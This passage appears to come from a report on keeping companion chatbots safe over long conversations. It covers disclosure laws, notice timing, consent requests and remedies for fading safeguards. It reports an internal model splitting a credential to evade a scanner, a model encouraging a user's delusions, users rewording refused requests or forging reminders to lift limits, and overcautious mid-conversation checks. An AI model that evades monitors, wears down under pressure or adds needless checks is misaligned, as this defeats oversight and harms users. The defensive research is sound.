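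Colorado may close this gap. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and MultiState lists it with the three-hour states. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), defines a continuous interaction as one that persists through temporary pauses and can run across several threads or chatbot profiles. A user who leaves one character to talk to another on the same app would still be in the same interaction. The state was taking comments until at least October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, so the final wording may differ.

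The safest approach is to count pauses toward the three hours, so that the app shows another notice if the user is writing and three hours have passed since the last one. The app can also show a notice whenever the user returns after half an hour or more, which would cover Washington's opening notice on most readings. This is a good time for one anyway, because people pay more attention to a familiar notice after a break.

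California's new law also limits a child to an hour per session and two hours a day on an operator's companions, unless a parent changes the settings. At one turn a minute, that is 60 turns per session and 120 per day, so the child couldn't reach turn 200 before the second day. But a conversation can outlast a session, because the law lets users aged 16 and 17 reopen a stored chat. The model would then resume at turn 61 with all the earlier text in its context. Legislators seem to have had fading in mind. Before an operator can turn on memory by default for these users, it needs guardrails against "degradation" of its safety measures, and the law lists limits on multi-turn conversations as one example.

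### Choosing the moment

An operator that wants to do more than the minimum can show notices at set time intervals, after a set number of turns, in response to events in the conversation, or when the user asks.

The statutes schedule notices by elapsed time, which is simple to implement and audit but doesn't account for what the user is talking about. If the rule is "at least every three hours", though, a notice can come early. An app could start looking for a natural pause after two and a half hours and interrupt only if it hasn't found one by the deadline. An early notice also brings the next deadline forward, but that seems a minor drawback if it avoids interrupting an emotional exchange.

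Timing notices by turn count follows the conversation more closely than timing them by the clock. If a test finds that users forget about storage by turn 100, a notice at turn 80 addresses that directly. But turn counts can't replace the clock. A user who takes two minutes per turn reaches the three-hour mark at turn 90. In fast role-play with one-line messages, 20 turns can pass in five minutes, so a notice every 20 turns would quickly become a nuisance.

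Triggers let the app show a notice when it is relevant. A question about a medicine dose can trigger a reminder that replies may be wrong, and the first mention of an illness can trigger a notice about data storage. Other useful triggers include a sincere question about whether a human is writing the replies, a compaction, and a change of model partway through a long relationship. The crisis rules in all twelve states already work this way. According to Tobey and colleagues, Oregon also requires operators to provide additional intervention if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

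It is difficult to detect when a notice is needed. A detector that wrongly fires on 1% of turns adds about two unnecessary notices to a 200-turn chat, which is tolerable. At 5%, it adds about ten, and notices are no longer rare. Failing to show a needed notice is worse than showing an unnecessary one because nobody sees the mistake.

Disclosing information only when users ask for it doesn't interrupt them. Every product should have a page listing what the company keeps, or a character that answers truthfully when asked about it. But users who have forgotten that the company stores their chats have no reason to look for the page or ask, so this can't be the only way to renew a disclosure.

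It is probably best to show most notices when something in the conversation triggers them, with timed notices as a backup to guarantee the legal minimum and a page that anyone can check.

### What form holds attention

The easiest legal option is a notice that stays on the screen. Connecticut accepts one, and MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that Colorado's draft would require one on services with a screen. The Colorado notice would have to be visually distinct and at least as large as the other text in the interface. Those requirements should help people see it at first, but studies of web banners suggest that many users will soon overlook a notice that never moves. An operator could therefore comply fully and still have users who never read it.

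There is better evidence for notices that make the user do something. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested "attractors", design features that draw attention to the important part of a dialog. Some were only visual, while others delayed people, for instance by making them move the pointer over the text or type it out before continuing. In one experiment, participants answered the same dialog repeatedly until they were used to it. The researchers then put critical information in a field that had previously held nothing useful. Participants with the delaying attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with the plain dialog.

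Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it couldn't show how much the repetition mattered. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment and added groups who had seen few repetitions. With the plain dialog, people who had seen many repetitions were about a third as likely to respond to the change as those who had seen few. With the best attractors, more repetition caused no significant drop. The main result held up, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

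These were artificial tasks with a right answer. A companion user made to type "I am talking to software" may do it as mechanically as clicking "OK", especially the fifth time. A short question might work better, because the user has to think about the fact to answer it. For example, the app could ask what would happen if the user wrote that they were in danger, offer "someone would be alerted" and "nobody would see it", and then give the right answer. Operators should limit these questions to perhaps one or two notices in a long chat, and never use them to delay someone in distress who is trying to write or reach a helpline.

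Varying the look of a notice also helps, as the studies of polymorphic warnings found. A safety notice shouldn't resemble the app's requests for a rating or an upgrade. For voice apps, which have no visual display, New York allows a spoken notice. It has to be short because it takes up a turn of the conversation and users can't skim it.

Some products suggest a break instead of restating a fact. In December 2024, Character.AI announced a notice for users who had spent an hour in one session, and in August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. A break reminder is easier to evaluate than most disclosures because testers can count how many users stop. They can compare the share who stop within five turns with the share in a group that gets the reminder later. They should also check whether the character's next reply begs the user to stay, which would undo the reminder.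 Washington's law requires reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from discouraging minors from taking breaks, and California's new law has a similar requirement.

### Reminding people that a companion isn't human

The legally required content of the reminders is narrow. New York's only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human. Morrison Foerster and *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) both report that the notice must also describe the AI as unable to feel human emotion, but the official section contains no such requirement. An operator that copied the longer wording would be adding a statement that some users may find painful.

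Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, doubt that even the shorter statement helps. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they already know they are talking to software. This casts doubt on lawmakers' assumption that people will grow less dependent on a companion if they remember it is software.

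The two researchers also argue that reminders could do harm in two ways. First, people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that the chatbot isn't human could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. Second, some users take comfort from a companion but feel sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder might leave an isolated person feeling more alone. They fear that, in the most extreme case, someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide.

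The first part of the argument is the best supported. It fits the UK persuasion experiment, in which 98% of people who saw no notice knew they had talked to a chatbot. The claims about harm are much less certain. People become attached to companion chatbots despite knowing what they are, but this doesn't show what a reminder at a particular moment would do. The fear about joining the chatbot is based on very few cases, and Campos-Castillo told Higley it was unclear whether an interest in alternate realities had led to risky chatbot use or outside stress had driven both.

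The two halves are also in tension. If a reminder tells users nothing they don't already know, it is hard to see how it could change how much they confide or how lonely they feel. It could do so only by making a familiar fact harder to ignore at that moment, which might also prompt someone to call a friend. The disagreement is therefore about what people do when a reminder makes the fact hard to ignore, and nobody has measured that.

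The case for reminders is strongest for people who, unlike the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe, do not "knowingly seek out a chatbot". Washington's legislators worried about children, for whom a companion may blur the line between a person and a program. Some adults are confused too. Even if only 2% of users say they don't know what they are talking to, and some of those answered carelessly, that could be as many as 20,000 people on an app with a million users. A fixed notice from the operator also gives users a reason to doubt a character that claims to be a nurse or a neighbor. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from contradicting the notice with such claims.

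Operators can meet the law and take the objection seriously by adding to the required statement. "You are not talking to a human" gives a lonely person nothing to act on. A notice could also tell them that software writes the replies, that nobody at the company is watching the conversation and able to send help, and how to reach a person who can. New York requires the first of these facts, and users are less likely to have worked out the other two from the conversation.

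### A trial that could settle it

A companion app could test these claims without breaking the reminder laws, because the laws set a minimum and the trial would only add to it. Everyone would get the opening notice and any reminder that falls due. The app would then randomly assign users to one of four groups for a month:

- no extra notices
- a suggestion to take a break every 30 turns, with no mention of AI
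- a notice every 30 turns that the companion isn't human
- the same notice with directions for reaching a person

The break group matters most for the comparison, because any interruption might annoy people, whatever it contains. At sign-up, users would answer questions about how lonely they were and whether they came for company. The app would record whether each notice appeared during an emotional exchange. At the end of some sessions, it would ask users how they felt. It would also track how much they disclosed and, at the end of the month, measure their dependence and their contact with other people.

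If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, users who get the notice that the companion isn't human will be no less dependent after a month than those who get the break suggestion, and they will feel worse, especially if they are lonely and the notice interrupts an emotional conversation. If the lawmakers are right, users who get the notice will be less dependent, and their mood will be about the same. If the two groups don't differ, the notice is probably harmless but useless, and the space would be better used for other facts.

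The trial would have to be large. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of users who feel worse after a session takes about 680 people per group, by the same formula as for recall. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share who report suicidal thoughts takes about 7,700 per group. A trial of that size would need clinicians watching the results as they came in and a rule for stopping early. It would also have to exclude people who were already suicidal when they joined, so its results wouldn't cover the users the researchers worry about most.

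### Asking for consent again

Repeating a disclosure informs the user but doesn't renew their consent, which requires a decision from them. The natural time to ask for that decision is when the user has shared a kind of data that the original agreement didn't cover, or when the company wants to use the data in a new way.

To detect new kinds of data, the app compares each message with the list of kinds the user has agreed to. When a message contains a kind that isn't on the list, the app keeps that part of the conversation out of long-term storage and training, though the model can still use it to reply. The app then asks a specific question, such as "You've mentioned a health condition. May we keep this after the chat ends?" Refusing has to be as easy as accepting, and the chat has to continue either way. If the user ignores the question, the app must treat that as a refusal.

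Because the app is holding the data back, it can wait to ask for consent until the subject changes or the session ends. Someone who has just revealed a psychiatric diagnosis is in a poor state to think about data retention, and showing them a dialog box then would be unkind.

A new use of chat data is different because it affects every user at once, including those who wrote private things months ago under the old terms. The consent request should cover old and future messages separately, so that a user can agree to training on new chats but refuse it for earlier ones.

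By turn 200, the companion-app user described earlier had shared five kinds of data that the original consent didn't cover. Asking for new consent for each kind could mean five requests in one evening, and people may click through them without reading.

Böhme and Köpsell showed how strong that habit can be in *Trained to Accept?* (2010), an experiment that varied the wording and buttons of a consent request shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the request looked like a software license agreement, the more people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to accept. The researchers concluded that years of license agreements had trained people to accept anything that resembled one. These people had chosen to install a privacy tool, so users of a companion app may be no more careful. The experiment measured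 a habit people already had. It didn't test repeated requests within one session, so it doesn't show how quickly a chatbot would create such a habit.

When users accept requests out of habit, a failing consent process can look successful. Suppose 30% of users accept anything, and half of the others agree after thinking about it. The acceptance rate is 65%, and just under half of those acceptances are automatic. If repeated requests raise the share who accept anything to 60%, the acceptance rate rises to 80%, but three-quarters of acceptances are now automatic. An operator that tracked only the acceptance rate would think users had become more comfortable.

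Response times are a better indication of whether users consider a consent request before answering. Böhme and Köpsell used them, along with visits to the help page, to tell considered answers from automatic ones. A 60-word request takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a user who accepts in two seconds hasn't read it. Testers can also compare a request to store a user's hobbies with one to share health data with advertisers. If users accept both equally often and equally fast, they probably aren't considering what they're agreeing to.

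The other remedy is to ask for consent less often. One request can cover both physical and mental health if it names both. The app can also delete information about debts and diagnoses when the chat ends unless the user chooses to save it, which removes the need for a request. California's new law takes this approach with children by turning persistent memory off by default. Deleting by default is also the only good option for facts about other people, because the app can't ask them for consent.

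### One chat under three schedules

Suppose an adult in New York talks to the imagined companion from 7:00 to 10:20 one evening, at one turn a minute. At eight points, a fact from the opening screens becomes important. This example omits crisis referrals because the law requires them under any schedule.

| Turn | What the user does | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Describes a sister's divorce | The company stores chats |
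| 58 | Asks how much of a painkiller is safe | Replies can be wrong, and the character isn't a clinician |
| 92 | Describes a heart problem | The company stores chats |
| 118 | Sincerely asks whether a person is typing | Software writes the replies |
| 141 | Reveals a psychiatric diagnosis | The company stores chats |
| 163 | Asks the character to keep an eye on them overnight | Nobody is watching |
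| 176 | Lists their debts | The company stores chats |
| 188 | Relies on the character to remember an allergy from turn 3 | The character's memory is limited |

A notice is in time if it contains the relevant fact and appears on the turn when it is needed or within the ten turns before it; otherwise, the moment counts as missed.

The first schedule is New York's minimum, with notices at turns 1 and 180 that the companion isn't human. The second shows all five facts at turn 1 and then every 20 turns. The third shows the opening notice and then relies on a detector, with the three-hour reminder as a backup. The detector catches 90% of such moments and wrongly fires on 1% of other turns.

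| Schedule | Notices shown | Moments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour minimum | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Every 20 turns | 11 | 4 of 8 |
| Triggered, with a clock behind it | About 10 | About 1 of 8 |

The three-hour minimum misses all eight moments, partly because of its timing and partly because the one fact it discloses is relevant only at turn 118. An hourly rule would show four notices and still miss all eight. Its reminder at turn 120 would come two turns after the user asked whether a person was typing, so the character's reply at turn 118 would matter far more than the reminder.

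A notice every 20 turns catches or misses a moment mostly by luck. The painkiller question at turn 58, for example, comes 18 turns after one notice and two turns before the next. Showing the notice every ten turns would catch all eight moments, but users would get the same five facts 21 times and would probably stop reading them well before the end.

The triggered schedule shows about as many notices as the 20-turn schedule but misses far fewer of the moments that need one. Its notices are the opening one, about seven correct triggers and about two false ones. The three-hour reminder is rarely needed, because the notice at turn 118 tells the user that no human is writing, which restarts the three-hour count. Four of the eight triggers concern storage, and these are the ones that could become consent requests, so an operator might combine the two about health.

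The count shows only which notices appear, not whether the user reads them, and it depends on the detector. If the detector caught 60% of the moments instead of 90%, the triggered schedule would miss about three, which is only slightly better than a notice every 20 turns. If it caught fewer than 50%, the triggered schedule would be worse than that fixed one. Detectors may also do less well late in a conversation, when users refer indirectly to things they have already explained. Someone who wrote "my bipolar diagnosis" at turn 20 would be easy to catch, but by turn 141 the same person might only write "it's back". Testers can plant direct and indirect messages both early and late in a conversation and compare how many the detector finds.

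## Keeping the model's safeguards in force

Notices and consent requests affect the user. To keep the model's own safety behavior from weakening, an operator can change the text the model reads or check the conversation with separate software. An operator with access to the model itself can also change how it processes text, or retrain it. Changing the text is cheapest and anyone can do it, but a model may not follow what it reads.

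### A better opening prompt

Some failures late in a conversation need only a clearer system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its consumer app. Other companies that build on these models don't get that update, so they have to write equivalent instructions themselves.

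A prompt can also set rules for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes several such rules for Claude Opus 4.7. If the model refuses a request for child safety reasons, it must treat every later request in that conversation with extreme caution. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, it must not give precise diet or exercise guidance for the rest of the conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a similar rule in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Once the model has declined to reproduce some lyrics, it must keep declining narrower or reworded requests until the conversation ends.

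These rules target the way users usually wear down safeguards, which is by rewording a refused request until the model accepts it. They may also help because a model that has just refused is more likely to refuse again. Anthropic's prompt includes no figures on how well the rules work.

A small pilot suggests that a single safety instruction at the start of a conversation can work as well as repeated reminders, at least for a while. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users to see how far a chatbot would endorse unsupported beliefs. Each user had one conversation with periodic grounding prompts, one with a single safety instruction at the start, and one with neither. Two judge models scored the 27 conversations from −1 to 4, with higher scores for more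 endorsement.

Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). It differed from the single opening instruction by only 0.03 points, far too small a difference to distinguish from chance with so few conversations. Twelve turns may be too few for the effect of an opening instruction to fade. Still, testers should compare reminders with a well-written opening prompt, because almost any intervention may seem effective compared with no instruction.

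### Repeating the instructions

Reinjection means repeating the original instructions later in the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared it with other kinds of reminder in 1,200 simulated conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD symptoms who was telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, or 14 turns. After every two turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54.

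The researchers inserted one of three texts: the full description of the student again, a two-sentence reminder to follow it, or a short instruction about the symptoms that had drifted. A separate model wrote this instruction after comparing the latest ratings with the first ones. Fixed reminders came after turns 4, 8 and 12, while adaptive ones came only when the total had moved at least about 4.3 points from its starting value.

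| Text inserted | Timing | Average score, first to last | Cut in the rate of decline after turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 to 7.6 | None |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Adaptive | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | Adaptive | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about what had drifted | Adaptive | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

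The percentages exclude the first four turns, when every group declined before any reminder could help. Over the whole conversation, the specific instructions reduced the average loss by about 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7, and reinjecting the full description reduced it by about a third.

Adaptive timing brought no overall gain. It can only trigger a reminder after the model has drifted, and in this experiment it didn't reduce the number of reminders. The typical adaptive conversation with short reminders used five, while the fixed schedule used three.

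The specific instructions may be less effective than the results suggest, because the model that wrote them was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success. The researchers also never tested these instructions on a fixed schedule. The experiment used simulated students, so we can only infer that the same methods would preserve a crisis referral. That inference seems reasonable when the model has stopped applying an instruction, but less so when a user is pushing the model to break it.

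For the imagined companion app, a specific instruction might read: "The user asked you not to discuss dieting. Your last reply suggested skipping lunch. Don't give diet advice, and return to what they said about their day." This tells the model what to change now, whereas with a copy of the system prompt it would have to find the relevant line among many others.

Each reminder in the experiment applied to only one reply before the software removed it, and the benefit faded quickly. With fixed reinjection, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 across those that didn't, although the second figure includes the steep early decline. Using five reminders instead of three made little difference to the final score, but both schedules gave a reminder just before the final measurement. The clearest benefit came at turn 12, when only the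 five-reminder schedule had given a recent reminder.

Cost is rarely a reason to remind a model less often. Inserting a 500-token prompt before every reply and then removing it adds 100,000 input tokens over 200 turns, or $0.80 at the earlier price of $8 per million tokens. Inserting it every ten turns and leaving every copy in the history adds about 960,000 tokens, or $7.68, because the old copies are processed again on every later turn. Without caching, the conversation itself costs $64.

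### What a reminder does besides remind

Ding and colleagues tried a much shorter reminder in their long coding sessions. They inserted a 78-token exchange in which the user told the model that it was an AI assistant without personal preferences, then demonstrated a strict output format. The exchange included scripted model replies acknowledging both. It raised scores for assistant-like manner almost to the maximum on nearly all the models, and the team detected no decay in the effect over the stretches they tested. Restating the instructions worked as well.

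But the scores also rose to near the maximum on models that had hardly drifted. On four other formatting tasks, the exchange improved compliance by 8.1 points, no more than a similarly structured exchange that didn't mention the persona did. Much of the effect may therefore come from interrupting the conversation and asking for compliance, regardless of the reminder's content. That could still be useful, but a reminder can push a model past its original behavior. For example, a companion character told that it has no opinions about the user might turn cold during a conversation about grief.

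Reminders may also do more for style than for safety. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) gave older open-weight models an instruction at turn 1 and tested whether they still followed it after 10, 25 and 50 turns (*We Are What We Repeatedly Do*). Some instructions concerned style, such as answering in bullet points, and others were protective, such as never writing a password or never using words like "bomb". The researchers filled the conversation with replies that followed the instruction, inserted one that broke it five turns before the end, and applied a remedy whenever they detected a breach. The table shows how often Gemma 2 27B followed the instruction at turn 50.

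| Remedy | Style instructions | Protective instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 58% |
| Repeat the instruction | 88% | 67% |
| Explain the lapse and repeat the instruction | 88% | 65% |
| Replace the bad reply with a corrected one | 21% | 57% |
| Summarize the conversation and repeat the instruction | 92% | 69% |
| Explain the lapse, show a corrected reply and repeat the instruction | 86% | 60% |

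Repeating the instruction almost completely fixed the style failures but raised compliance with protective instructions by only 9 percentage points. Judging by the percentages, each compliance rate for protective instructions is based on about 150 replies, so that gain could be due to chance. On the smaller Gemma 7B, repeating the instruction lowered compliance with protective instructions from 67% to 62%.

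The longest remedy did even worse on the smaller model, with 53%. Robinette and colleagues attribute this to the corrections, which kept repeating the words the model was supposed to avoid. A safety reminder should therefore describe a forbidden subject without quoting the content. For example, "Don't suggest ways to eat less" is safer than a list of diets the model mustn't mention.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers varied how often the instruction appeared and whether the earlier replies had followed it. Earlier compliance mattered more than frequency. The instruction worked best when it appeared in every user message and the model had a history of following it, so operators should step in after the first lapse.

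### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic has used this kind of remedy in its consumer app. According to the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 2026, the company may add a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of a user's message to help the model remember its instructions. The model should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

Putting the reminder in the user's message places it close to the reply, but users could then type a fake reminder to try to lift a restriction. Anthropic's prompt therefore tells the model that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions and that it should be cautious about text in a user's message that suggests otherwise. Any operator that copies the method needs a similar rule.

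Some users strongly dislike the reminder. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that it turned Claude from a collaborator into a critic partway through a conversation. The reminder, which users could read in the model's displayed reasoning, told Claude not to open with praise, to look for flaws in users' theories, and to watch for signs of mania or psychosis. One user he quotes said every long conversation had become a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. Codependent AI, a user blog, reports that many people began getting the reminders again in 2026.

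Fitzgerald's article is one-sided, and neither it nor Anthropic's prompt provides data on how the reminder changes replies. The instructions he quotes also have a sensible purpose. In the case studies by Lu and colleagues, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions, and this kind of caution was needed. But someone editing a novel at turn 150 has given no reason for a mental health check, and a sudden change of tone can feel like an accusation.

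Fitzgerald wants to hide safety instructions from users. Users then wouldn't have to read them, but they would still notice if the model suddenly became colder. It would be better to narrow the reminder so that it repeats only the instructions that matter in the current conversation and tells the model to keep its tone. If the model should never flatter users, that instruction belongs in the opening prompt, where it applies from turn 1 and causes no change at turn 100.

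### Notes that survive the conversation

A reminder that repeats the operator's instructions can't restore something the user said at turn 12 if compaction has removed it. To recover that information, the system needs a record outside the conversation.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are meant to help ChatGPT interpret a seemingly harmless request in light of what the user said in an earlier conversation.

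OpenAI reported the summaries together with new training and policies, so the gains of 50% and 16% in long single conversations, described earlier, can't be credited to the summaries alone. This is especially true because a model can often read the earlier part of such a conversation directly. Across separate conversations, safe responses with GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no base rates for these figures either.

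In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make a model treat a user as dangerous because of a scene in their short story, or miss a real threat mislabeled as fiction.

An operator can apply the same idea within one long chat. When the companion app's user sets a limit or mentions a warning sign, the software can save a line such as "Asked not to discuss dieting (turn 3)" and include it with the system prompt in every request, so that compaction can't remove it. The model may still ignore the line, as the agent in the inbox test sometimes ignored the user's instruction even when the summary had kept it. The notes also store sensitive data, so the consent screen has to cover them, and users should be able to correct a limit the software recorded wrongly.

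If the notes are reliable, an operator can also start the model on a fresh context while the user continues the same chat. This removes earlier lapses and accumulated tone along with the rest of the text. Microsoft's early cap on Bing sessions was a cruder version that ended the conversation and carried nothing over. After a reset, the model has only the notes to work from. They may omit a dose it recommended ten turns ago, and a user who asks about that dose could then get a dangerous answer.

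### Checks outside the model

A separate program can screen messages without relying on the chat model's memory. In a four-turn adversarial test of medical questions, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unsafe replies rose from 35% at turn 1 to nearly 80% at turn 4. A small classifier that read the user's messages cut the turn-4 rate by 52 percentage points, but it also flagged 45% of harmless questions.

If the classifier flags 45% of harmless messages, a harmless 200-turn conversation would get 90 false flags. Most flags would be false even in a product where danger is fairly common. If 100 of 10,000 messages are dangerous and the classifier catches 65 of them, it would also flag 4,455 harmless messages, so only about 1.4% of its flags would be correct.

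Whether flagging 45% of ordinary medical questions is tolerable depends on what a flag does. Refusing to answer that many would ruin the product. But a flag could instead trigger the insertion of the relevant instruction before the next reply, which costs a fraction of a cent, or send the conversation to a more accurate and more expensive judge. Anthropic's prompt describes a similar system, in which a classifier can trigger some of the reminders.

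A classifier that reads one message at a time also misses danger that depends on earlier messages. "How many of these can I take?" is an ordinary question unless the user mentioned suicidal thoughts at turn 40. OpenAI had this problem with its long-running internal model, which once split a credential in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognize it. The company added a monitor that reads the whole run, can pause it, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

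OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It did not publish counts. It has kept tuning the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

A coding agent can be paused for a few minutes with little harm, but pausing a chat with someone in distress could leave them alone when they need help. In a companion app, the monitor should replace the unsafe reply with one that offers help and keep the conversation open. The user shouldn't decide whether an alarm was false, because someone who wants a dangerous answer will say it was.

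### Changing attention and activations

Operators that run an open-weight model themselves can alter its calculations, for example by changing how much attention each part of the conversation gets. Li and colleagues proposed one such method, split-softmax, in their 2024 study of drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes it as a way to guarantee the system prompt a minimum share of attention however long the conversation becomes.

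For example, suppose the system prompt would get 0.8% of an attention head's weight at turn 200, and the method raises its share to 10%:

1. The software adds up the weights on the system prompt's tokens, which come to 0.8%.
2. It multiplies each of those weights by 12.5, so that they add up to 10%.
3. It multiplies the weights on all other tokens by about 0.91, so that the total is still 100%.
4. The model continues its calculation with the new weights.

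Guaranteeing the instructions a share of the model's attention leaves a little less for the conversation. If that share is too large, the model may follow its instructions well but miss what the user has just written.

Robinette and colleagues tested a stronger version, which they call instruction-guided attention. It calculates attention separately for the instruction and the conversation, then combines the two results:

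result = 0.6 × instruction result + 0.4 × conversation result

The instruction therefore has the same influence at turn 50 as at turn 10. On Gemma 2 27B, average compliance rose from 46% to 83%, the source of the paper's headline improvement of 79%. Compliance with protective instructions at turn 50 rose from 58% to 76%, more than with any of the prompt remedies. On Gemma 7B, however, average compliance fell from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model began to deflect questions, so a setting that works on one model may not work on another.

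Activation capping, from Lu and colleagues, limits how far a model can move along the Assistant Axis, away from its usual character. At each chosen layer, the software updates the activations h for every token:

new h = h − v × min(position − floor, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and the position is how far h lies along it. If the floor is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2 × v, which raises the position to 5. The software leaves all other directions unchanged, so the model can still discuss any subject.

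To choose the floor, the researchers measured positions in 912,000 replies and tried several percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability, and was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to late part of each network.

On 1,100 prompts that used a harmful persona to get a harmful answer, capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the result on new prompts may be somewhat worse. Without capping, the harmful-persona prompts had succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave more than a quarter of them working.

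The replayed conversations are more relevant to fading. In one, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. The original model promised to be with them forever, while the capped model still offered support but encouraged contact with others. In another role, as an insider-trading broker, the capped model stayed in character but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

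That last result is encouraging for companion apps, which need a model to stay in character and remain safe. But it comes from one conversation, and a floor set for an ordinary assistant could make a companion sound like a consultant. Capping also doesn't help when a safeguard fails while the model still sounds professional. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, steering along one axis didn't restore the assistant-like scores, but a short reminder did.

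### Training for long conversations

Retraining is the most invasive remedy because it changes the model's behavior everywhere, and usually only the developer can do it. OpenAI trained its long-running internal model to remember instructions better. The company says, without giving figures, that the model then "remained aligned through longer rollouts". In those runs, the model worked independently, with no user arguing with it or confiding in it.

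*Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues that more closely resembles conversation. They scored how consistently a model kept to a persona over several turns and used the score as a reward in training, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. The same approach could reward a model for giving the same crisis referral at turn 200 as at turn 1. But consistency alone would be a poor reward, because a model that gave the same bad referral every time would still score highly.

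OpenAI also turned failures from real use into new tests, and found that models that improved on those tests behaved more safely in use. An operator can't retrain a commercial model, but it can turn its own failures into tests and, with users' permission, send the failed conversations to the developer. It should keep some of these conversations out of training, because otherwise a later test may show only that the model has learned those particular cases.

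### Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

The controls used to find the cause of a late failure also indicate where to start.

| What the controls showed | What to try first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard fails in a fresh chat too | Rewrite the system prompt or change the model | Reminders would only repeat an instruction that doesn't work |
| It fails after long neutral text | Reinject the relevant instruction near the latest message | The effect wears off between reminders |
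| It fails after compaction | Keep protected notes with the system prompt | The model has the note but doesn't follow it |
| Neutralizing the model's earlier replies helps | Name the lapse in a specific instruction, or start a fresh context with notes | The new context lacks an important detail |
| A practical conversation works better than an emotional one | Use a specific instruction, or activation capping on an open-weight model | The model becomes cold |
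| Removing the user's insistence helps | Tell the model to maintain earlier refusals, and add an outside check | The model refuses a reasonable clarification |
| The risk is small but the same at every turn | Add an outside check, or ask the developer for better training | False alarms add up |

In the earlier example, crisis referrals fell from 96% in fresh chats to 75% in long emotional ones and 60% after compaction. Restoring the instruction in the full conversation raised referrals from 75% to 90%. The team would begin by using protected notes to address the loss from compaction and a short reinjected instruction to address the rest. It should test the two separately before combining them, because otherwise it might keep a remedy that doesn't help.

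The new test should use the same probes, judge and model version as the old one, but include some scenarios the team didn't use while writing the remedy. By the formula used for recall, detecting a rise from 75% to 90% takes about 97 conversations per version. If the app inserts a reminder every 20 turns, testers should probe at turns 99 and 199, just before the next one is due. Probing right after a reminder would make the safeguard look stronger than it is for most of the conversation.

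The team also has to rerun ordinary chats. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported in May that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why the model was doing this. Nothing links this behavior to a safety reminder, but a test that used only crises would miss behavior like it. OpenAI compared everyday replies written with and without its safety summaries, and users had no meaningful preference.

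For the companion app, a few hundred long chats about work, recipes and television would be enough. Testers can count unneeded crisis referrals, refusals and abrupt changes of tone, and have people compare replies without knowing which version produced them. The testers should decide beforehand how many unneeded referrals they will accept. If the remedy restores the referral rate in real crises to 90% but also sends one in ten people to a helpline for saying that work is killing them, the team should narrow the instruction and run both tests again.
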